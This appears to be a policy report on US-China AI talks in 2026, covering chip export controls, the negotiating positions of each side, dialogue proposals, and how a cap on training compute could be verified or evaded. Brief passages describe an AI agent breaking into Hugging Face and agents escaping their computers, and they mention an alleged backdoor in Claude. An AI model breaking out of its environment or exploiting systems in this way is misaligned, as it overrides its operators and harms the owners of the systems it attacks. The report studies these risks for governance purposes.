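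The quotation from Bessent appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. The report argues that the two governments do not need to trust each other as long as both understand how severe the risks are. In the game, this is true only if the fear is very strong. An accident could also happen while both countries were racing, which would lower the value of that outcome. If the value fell from 1 to 0.5, restraint would be the better choice once p was above a third. If it fell below 0, restraint would be better whatever the other side did. Leaders would then have to believe that a race was worse than letting the other country win, and neither president has spoken as if he believes this.

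The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Time.** Governments can respond to each other. If they made the same choice every year in the original game, racing would gain one point in the first year and then cost two points in every later year once the rival raced as well. Restraint could therefore pay, but only if each side could see what the other was doing and neither could win for good in the first year.
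- **Companies.** The model treats each country as a single player. In reality several American companies are racing each other, as are several Chinese ones, and a government that wanted restraint would have to impose it on all of them.
- **Differences between the countries.** The country that is ahead may value restraint differently from the one that is behind, since a pause would preserve its lead.
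- **Smaller forms of cooperation.** A hotline or an exchange of testing methods does not require either country to slow down.

The numbers are also invented, so they illustrate the reasoning rather than predict what either government would do. But the omission of smaller forms of cooperation matters most for diplomacy. Fear of losing a race can explain why the governments have not agreed to limit AI development, but not why their officials went 28 months without formal talks about AI.

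### The argument over what to discuss

Chinese officials have wanted to discuss chip controls whenever they discuss AI. American officials have kept the two subjects separate. Before the Geneva talks, one said that technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to DT Next's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

Each government's position makes sense from its own point of view. If Washington relaxed a chip control in return for a safety measure, it would be rewarding China for something that should benefit China anyway, and China could then demand a concession for every further measure. If Beijing cooperated on safety while the controls stayed in place, it would lose a chance to get them relaxed and might seem to accept them as a legitimate security measure.

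Researchers at Fudan University wrote after the May 2026 summit that chips were the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of whether the two sides were sincere about AI talks. Outsiders can check chip deliveries more easily than a government's concern about AI. But few chips arrived, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, so deliveries are a poor measure of American sincerity alone. The Fudan researchers also saw the American conditions as part of the problem, arguing that the requirement to test chips in the United States raised fears of tampering and that accepting it would recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain. With these conditions attached, the concession could not earn the United States much goodwill.

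The United States has not kept chip controls entirely separate from AI talks. After the Beijing summit, Trump first said that chip controls "didn't come up" and then that they "did come up", the Fudan researchers noted. Two months later, AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reported that Washington had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The delay suggests that US officials thought controls could affect diplomacy, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that linking the two subjects sometimes works.

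On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, set two conditions for substantive talks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), it wanted the two countries to distinguish jointly between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", and said the United States must first prove that its own companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.

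The Center for American Progress thought the United States had already done most of what the post asked for on regulating companies. The government had temporarily taken Anthropic's best models off the market and limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and an Illinois law will require independent audits. This view is a little generous, because the audits do not begin until 2028 and the federal framework for reviewing models is secret, so Chinese officials cannot check how strictly it treats American companies.

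The line between security and competition will be harder to settle, because the US and Chinese governments disagree about whether the chip controls are a security measure or a competitive one. If they had to agree on that line before discussing anything else, they would first have to resolve their oldest dispute about AI. They could instead agree on a few clear threats, such as AI-designed biological weapons, and leave chips for another forum.

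### Do the controls help or harm the talks?

Opponents of the export controls think the policy makes agreement on AI safety less likely. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued after the Geneva talks that governments cannot fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of their relationship. It cited China's complaint during the talks about American restrictions. Xiao similarly argues that new sanctions just before a dialogue leave technical experts less political room to cooperate.

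Bessent takes nearly the opposite view. He said in May 2026 that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this view, the controls would help the talks because they are meant to protect that lead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, makes the more modest claim that even an escalation of controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary).

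| Period | Controls | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | BIS tightens its chip limits | China attends the Bletchley summit; the presidents agree on government talks |
| May 2024 | The 2023 limits remain in force | Officials meet in Geneva but arrange no second round |
| December 2024–April 2025 | The United States restricts memory, lists more companies and stops H20 sales | None |
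| July 2025–May 2026 | The United States allows H20 sales and then H200 sales | None until May 2026, when the presidents agree to start a dialogue |
| November 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect | The presidents discuss AI; no separate session of the dialogue is publicly known |

The events of 2023 support McGuire, because China went to Bletchley and agreed to AI talks within a month of the tighter chip rules. The remote access rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", although neither government published a text.

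The gap in talks from 2024 to 2026 fits the view that export controls harm cooperation, but the American election and the tariff dispute are also likely causes. Loosening the controls had no quick effect, as ten months passed between the promise to license H20 sales and the agreement to start a dialogue. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted in September that the governments had signed nothing on AI after the May summit and that the licensed chips were still not shipping.

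The best evidence for Bessent's view is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call its announcement on 7 April 2026 the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, but included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Analysts told Reuters that Mythos was among Beijing's priorities for the talks. An American company's lead in a dangerous capability had therefore given China a reason to talk.

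But this is evidence about the lead, not the chip controls, which may account for only part of it. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators explained the timing in the opposite way, saying Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Each explanation lets one government tell its public that the other entered talks out of weakness.

Export controls have not prevented the two governments from meeting. It is much less clear whether they make the meetings less productive, because too many other things changed at the same time. The most likely harm is indirect, in that each new control gives Chinese officials another complaint to raise in a short meeting and makes it harder for those who favour cooperation to argue that American offers are sincere.

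### Distrust of motives

Many Chinese commentators believe that the United States uses safety concerns to protect its commercial position. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, told readers before the September talks that Washington wanted global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries. He also called Trump's friendlier approach a tactic for the midterm elections and predicted that containment would become more obvious after the vote. The remote access rule came out two weeks after the election, which probably seemed to confirm this to people who shared his view. But Trump travelled to China that same week, and the plans for a dialogue and an incident channel remained in place.

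Such critics could also cite Bessent himself. In May, according to the Fudan University researchers, he said the United States would put its "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The researchers saw this as an attempt to set global rules through a dialogue that was supposed to be about shared risks.

American suspicion is partly about China's armed forces and partly about copying. In September 2026, shortly before the New York talks, the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation in April "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). American officials who believe Chinese companies are copying American models will be reluctant to explain how those models work, even for safety's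 sake.

Each country also distrusts the security of the other's technology. Xiao reports that a Chinese government database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment. Some of these worries may be justified, but they make cooperation harder. Chinese officials who think an American model contains a backdoor, for example, will be reluctant to install an American testing tool.

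Arguments for talks can create suspicion. In July, former US officials argued that a dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less at the meeting.

### Who should be in the room

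MacCarthy and Schonander blame part of the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between the delegations. In their account, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted from AI risks towards politics and trade.

The delegations were less mismatched than that account suggests. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) notes that China's delegation also included officials from technical ministries, and the Americans who led their side were technology policy officials, not engineers. The more important difference was that Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, was responsible for relations with the United States and so had strong reason to raise issues from across the relationship, including chip controls.

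By 2026 the complaint had partly reversed. One of the sources in AsiaOne's report said China wanted technical rather than political discussions with the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they quote, said sending someone so senior would help only if both sides also brought experts in cybersecurity, intelligence and the work of AI laboratories.

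In the end, trade negotiators led both delegations in New York, which removed the mismatch in rank and responsibility. Bessent and He Lifeng can commit their governments far more easily than the officials who met in Geneva could. But someone still has to define a serious loss of control, and trade negotiators are unlikely to have the expertise. Fudan University's researchers attribute Bessent's prominence partly to the departure in March of David Sacks, who had been Trump's main AI adviser.

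Xiao describes a wider "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups know most about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis. The gap exists in both countries, so sending more senior officials will not close it.

### Domestic limits

In the United States, support for talking to China about AI does not follow party lines, so a president cannot rely on either party to defend an agreement. Semafor found that even people who saw value in talks were wary of trusting China, while others thought talks could backfire. Shortly before the May summit, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell America's most advanced technology to a country that could reverse engineer it.

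Trump has also limited his own options. On 14 September, he dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president. An agreement that required new rules for American companies would contradict that position. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials were nevertheless discussing guardrails with China. Those officials have more room to pursue arrangements that Trump can describe as communication, such as the incident channel, than anything that looks like regulation.

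The midterm elections made subjects other than AI more attractive. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. A farm deal could also help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in November. In an hour-long meeting with Xi, a promise to buy more American crops offers a quicker political reward than an agreed definition of a dangerous AI incident.

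Chinese politics is harder to observe. In late July, officials were still discussing which ministries should take part in talks planned for September. Less than three weeks before the talks, Xiao wrote that Beijing had not publicly stated a clear agenda or specific aims, which left the United States to propose many of the topics. Any of the several ministries involved could object to a proposal, so staying silent may have been easier than agreeing on a common position.

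China also has a foreign policy interest in open-weight models, because it offers them to other countries as an alternative to American services. An agreement to restrict dangerous models could therefore reduce China's influence abroad. Yet Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models, partly because of what Mythos could do. If they adopt such limits, they will probably be acting on their own fear of the models rather than at Washington's request.

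### Three proposals for the dialogue

In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to exchange methods for testing and controlling AI models. They borrowed the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Each country would adopt a safety practice because it found the practice useful, whether or not the other did the same, and the two governments would not trade concessions.

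The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go further and discuss how to "pace the frontier", meaning to control the speed at which companies develop the most advanced AI. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had used the phrase in an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The think tank proposed starting with an American technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and then working towards five results:

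- an emergency channel, which it called an "AI red phone"
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

Xiao's proposal of 3 September divides the agenda into misuse by criminals and terrorists, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider social effects. Misuse seemed to offer the clearest chance of early cooperation, for example through voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks. Social effects, such as those on children and jobs, might be the least sensitive subject and an easy way to show goodwill. Xiao also wanted places where American and Chinese scientists could meet, in other countries if necessary, without endangering their careers or future travel.

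| | MacCarthy and Schonander | Center for American Progress | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Exchange technical methods | Discuss how to pace AI development | Manage shared risks and reduce misunderstandings |
| Limits on AI development | Not until there is more trust | Explore them now | None proposed |
| Chip controls | Keep them out of the talks | Do not let them take over the meeting | Avoid new restrictions just before it |
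| Emergencies | Possibly contact each other between meetings | Set up a "red phone" | Name contact points in the relevant agencies |

MacCarthy and Schonander's approach has the best chance of surviving a bad relationship because it depends least on trust, since neither side has to choose restraint. They also advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict open-weight models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to make it less competitive. But the approach does not address the race itself. If both countries test their models better but release them faster, the risk could still grow.

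The Center for American Progress addresses that problem directly by asking the two governments to discuss pacing. But it made the request after more than two years without formal AI talks, and less than two weeks after Bessent had rejected a pause. Its proposal on research is easier to adopt, because the United States could gain from publishing its work even if China did not do the same. Chinese developers might use the published methods in open-weight models that people around the world then download.

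McGuire and Triolo took positions between these two. McGuire wanted agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development somewhat and American development modestly. Triolo thought the governments could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines in areas such as cyber operations and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

By December, the two governments had agreed on measures closest to those in the more cautious proposals. They planned an incident channel, which all three proposals allowed for in some form, and Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices much like the one MacCarthy and Schonander described. The presidents did not issue the joint statement on loss of control that the Center for American Progress wanted.

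Washington would give up little by granting Xiao's request about timing for a few weeks at a time, though China could abuse a longer promise by arranging one meeting after another. The United States had in effect followed this advice in July by holding back its blacklist, but not in November, when BIS issued the remote access rule three days before the presidents met.

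## What safety cooperation could reveal, and how compliance could be checked

Governments that want to cooperate on AI safety must decide how much to show each other. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, and a rival may learn from a test for dangerous abilities how to bring them out. An agreement to limit AI would be harder still, because each government would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors could collect some of that proof today, but they would see things both governments would rather hide. The tools that would protect those secrets exist mainly as designs, simulations and small pilots. Governments would need much less proof to share incident warnings or agree on common definitions.

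### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks a government might see in AI safety research with a rival.

Joint safety work could advance AI capabilities everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model better at following instructions and so easier to sell. A country that wanted to be the only one with such an improvement would lose that advantage by developing it jointly.

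Sharing safety testing work could also help the rival more than the country that shares it. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers look for ways to draw out its full abilities. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models. If American testers discovered a better technique and shared it, Chinese developers could immediately use it to improve their own models.

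Some joint research would expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak, and a joint study would give the rival that knowledge.

Finally, cooperation could give a rival the chance to do harm. The rival might hide a backdoor in software that both countries then install, or use shared computers to design weapons.

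### Which kinds of work are easier

Bucknall and colleagues applied these risks to four areas of research. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Lets the rival do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, unless a check uncovers something new about a model | Unlikely if the check only confirms what both sides know | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A partner could plant flaws in the checking tools |
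| Shared protocols | Unlikely, since they write down existing knowledge | Unlikely, for the same reason | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | No direct way, but countries may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Possible, since the same tools speed up other research | Possible, but both sides can use what they build | Likely if it connects to national systems | Partners could misuse the computers or tamper with them |
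| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, if developers aim for high scores | Likely if testers share ways to draw out a model's abilities | Likely for cyberattacks or weapons, unlikely for bias | Possible if partners get access to models and test systems |

They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't reveal how to train a better one, and a protocol mostly records practices both sides already know.

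That judgement is sound for protocols, though they are easy partly because they commit governments to so little. It is less convincing for verification, where the two remaining risks are the ones that most worry security officials. Bucknall and colleagues themselves warn of "verification backdoors", flaws that a partner could build into a checking tool it helped to design and later use to fake compliance. A flawed tool could be worse than none, because a false result would lead the other government to lower its guard.

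One proposal is to develop verification tools in public and pay people who find flaws. This works well for software, which anyone can read, but less well for chips, because a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a finished chip to its design as an unsolved problem. Chinese officials have already alleged that Nvidia's H20 contains a backdoor, so they would be unlikely to trust an American chip to report on a Chinese data centre. American officials would have similar doubts about a Huawei chip.

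The comparison also leaves out benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to measure. Joint tests of whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons would be riskier than a shared glossary, but they might prevent far more harm.

### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight published proposals, four of which name a level above which training would be banned, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would need about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations.

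Baker and colleagues break compliance checking into four questions: whether companies did the work they declared, whether that work obeyed the rule, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are data centres that nobody declared. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so strengthening the others does little good.

Checking the limit could work as follows:

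1. Each government declares its large data centres and the number of chips in them. Companies declare what they ran, including their training code, data and finished models, in a form that inspectors can test but not copy.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave unnoticed.
3. The governments agree to ignore sites too small to matter.
4. Inspectors work out whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden training run.
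5. Both governments look for sites that the other failed to declare.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the fourth step "compute accounting". A country with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, the remaining 44 million chip-hours are too few to exceed the limit, but if they can confirm only 90%, the 88 million left over are enough.

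The more chips a country has, the more exact this accounting must be. A forbidden run would use only about 0.5% of a year's computing at the American data centre Colossus 2. A limit at this level would therefore be harder to check in the United States than in China.

Inspectors could check a company's account of its work by repeating a sample of that work and comparing the results. They would need a separate set of computers that both governments trusted not to leak the company's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

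### What a power meter can show

Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's electricity use for signs of a large training run. The chips in such a run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the whole building's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that answer users' questions do not work in step, so their combined power use lacks this pattern.

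*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to find this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, five minutes of data were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work between exchanges worked. It hid the rhythm in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model this way.

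These results come from simulated data centres, so the method may do worse in a real one. Other equipment with a similar cycle can set off false alarms, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could hide the pattern completely. The method can detect that training is taking place but can't measure how many operations the run has used in total, so it would be most useful at a site whose owner claimed to be doing no training.

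### What inspectors could learn by accident

The information needed to prove compliance includes some of a company's most valuable secrets, such as its models and training methods. Inspectors in a data centre could also learn about its hardware, its security systems and their weaknesses. Even power meter readings reveal something about the size of a model and the way the chips are connected, because both affect the length of the training cycle. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may also run secret work in the same data centres.

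A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues think governments could accept this risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. One possible answer is confidential computing, a hardware feature that runs only a program both sides have approved. A company could submit an encrypted model and inspectors an encrypted test, and the program would report only whether the model had passed. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. Their security may be good enough for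 a company and a friendly regulator, but not for two governments with skilled hackers.

### What inspectors could miss

Satellites can find most data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that detection becomes much harder below this size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner actively hides it, and 10,000 would be enough to break the limit within a year.

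Sales records help, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to account for, because a Chinese company that declared them would be admitting that it had chips the United States had forbidden it to buy. An agreement would therefore probably need an amnesty.

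A cheater could also divide a training run among many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied whether American electricity records could expose such sites. A group of 16 H100s, with its cooling, uses about as much power as 20 homes, day and night. It would stand out if it had its own meter, because most businesses use much less power at night. It would be harder to detect inside a business that used at least five times as much electricity as the group.

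Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide such a group, and that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 groups to finish within two years. Inspectors would have to find only one:

Chance of missing every group = (1 − share of sites inspected)^number of groups

Inspecting 2.3% of the sites, or roughly 2,650 a year for two years, would reduce that chance to about 5%. This is feasible, since American workplace safety inspectors make around 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10^25 operations would be much harder to catch because it would need only 13 groups, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year.

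These figures apply only if inspectors can trust the electricity records. That is a reasonable assumption when an American agency is looking for a dishonest American company, but a government hiding its own project could falsify the records. Neither government is likely to let the other make thousands of surprise visits to its factories.

The agreement would also have to cover countries that rent out computing power. Otherwise a Chinese or American company could carry out forbidden training in Malaysia, for example. The limit would become less useful over time, since better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing power. Once a model has been trained, a few chips may be enough to misuse it, and checks on large data centres would probably miss such misuse.

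### How close the tools are

Harack and colleagues judged which agreements governments could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
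| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies on computers | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They made pessimistic assumptions about the technology, for example that companies could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But the forecast for data centres depends on a serious effort by governments, and in 2026 the work was still small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the tools most needed to verify a treaty still required research and development. These included meters built into chips, methods of proving how a company trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

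Engineers have begun to test some of the tools. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is using one rack of Nvidia H200s to build a system that records the data passing between chips and repeats some of their work. Amodo also reports that Lucid Computing is testing similar tools on H100s, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results. Amodo sells engineering in this field, so it has a reason to be optimistic. Its rack holds dozens of chips at most, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in a frontier data centre.

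Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about acting soon, even though they thought most of the technology needed years of work. They argued that physical inspections could often replace it. Inspectors can count chips without new technology, and Baker and colleagues add that interviews and rewards for whistleblowers need little preparation. But because the tools for protecting secrets are not ready, governments would have to give inspectors more access. An agreement made in an emergency would therefore expose more secrets than one made after several years of preparation.

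### Lessons from the Cold War

The United States told Soviet engineers about permissive action links, which are locks for nuclear weapons. It did not need to check whether the Soviets used them, because the locks made accidents less likely without making the weapons more powerful. A method of keeping an AI agent from escaping its computers could be similar, and a country might publish it for the same reason. The comparison fails for methods that change the model itself, such as learning from human feedback, because they can make the model more capable as well as safer.

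The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the closest precedent for a computing limit. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect two years later. Engineers from the United States and China could similarly run an agreed training job on a test cluster and compare their meter readings. This would provide some of the real measurements that Kimpson and colleagues lacked, without exposing any company's model.

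However, unlike a large underground explosion, a training run produces no signal that instruments in other countries can detect. Computing is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, while the size of an explosion directly measures a bomb's power.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country below could inspect them before take-off. Governments could limit a power meter in the same way, since Kimpson and colleagues' method needs only a few readings a second. A probe on a chip's own power cables can take about a million times as many and reveal much more. But unlike tanks and trucks, which a camera can tell apart, AI chips look the same whatever they are running. The treaty also depended on political relations. The United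 States left it in 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left the following year.

Nuclear inspectors had another advantage because they could measure what a treaty banned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by the radiation from their warheads. No measurement yet shows whether an AI model will cause harm.

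Nuclear work also leaves traces. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections, cameras, satellite images and records of nuclear material with samples that can reveal undeclared activity. If a chip's owner erases its memory, the chip keeps no comparable trace of the model it trained.

### Measures that need little verification

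MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" action, which rests on the idea that some measures are worth taking even if the other country cheats. Their example is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Each government already had reasons to follow that policy, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. This approach cannot get a government to stop a training run it thinks it needs, but it suits incident warnings, definitions and shared protocols.

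A useful warning about an escaped AI agent, sent through the incident channel planned in 2026, would include when the agent escaped, which networks it had reached, how it broke into computers, and how to recognise and stop it. The warning would not need to include the model's weights or training code. The most sensitive detail would be any unknown software flaw the agent was exploiting, because the receiving government could exploit it too before anyone fixed it. That government could partly check the warning by looking for the reported attack on its own networks.

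Neither government could be sure that the other was reporting every incident. But each would be no worse off than without the channel, as long as it did not treat silence as proof that nothing had happened.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident. Public databases rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. A severity scale would also help. The nuclear industry's seven-level scale lets officials in different countries quickly understand how serious an accident is.

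"Loss of control" needs a definition too. The Center for American Progress cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who found that Chinese sources use the phrase in many different ways. The Center recommends starting with a narrow definition of a genuine security threat and expanding it later. Officials could test a definition on past cases, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, to see whether both sides classify them the same way.

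Shared protocols could build on promises companies have already made. American and Chinese developers have signed separate sets of voluntary safety commitments, and a few, such as Zhipu, have signed international ones. The two governments could compare what these commitments require before a model is released, which test results should stop the release, and what the developer must do next.

The United States and China could also agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft. Countries already use common standards for encryption while keeping their own keys secret. A standard for weights could likewise specify how well a developer must protect them without revealing how any particular company does it.
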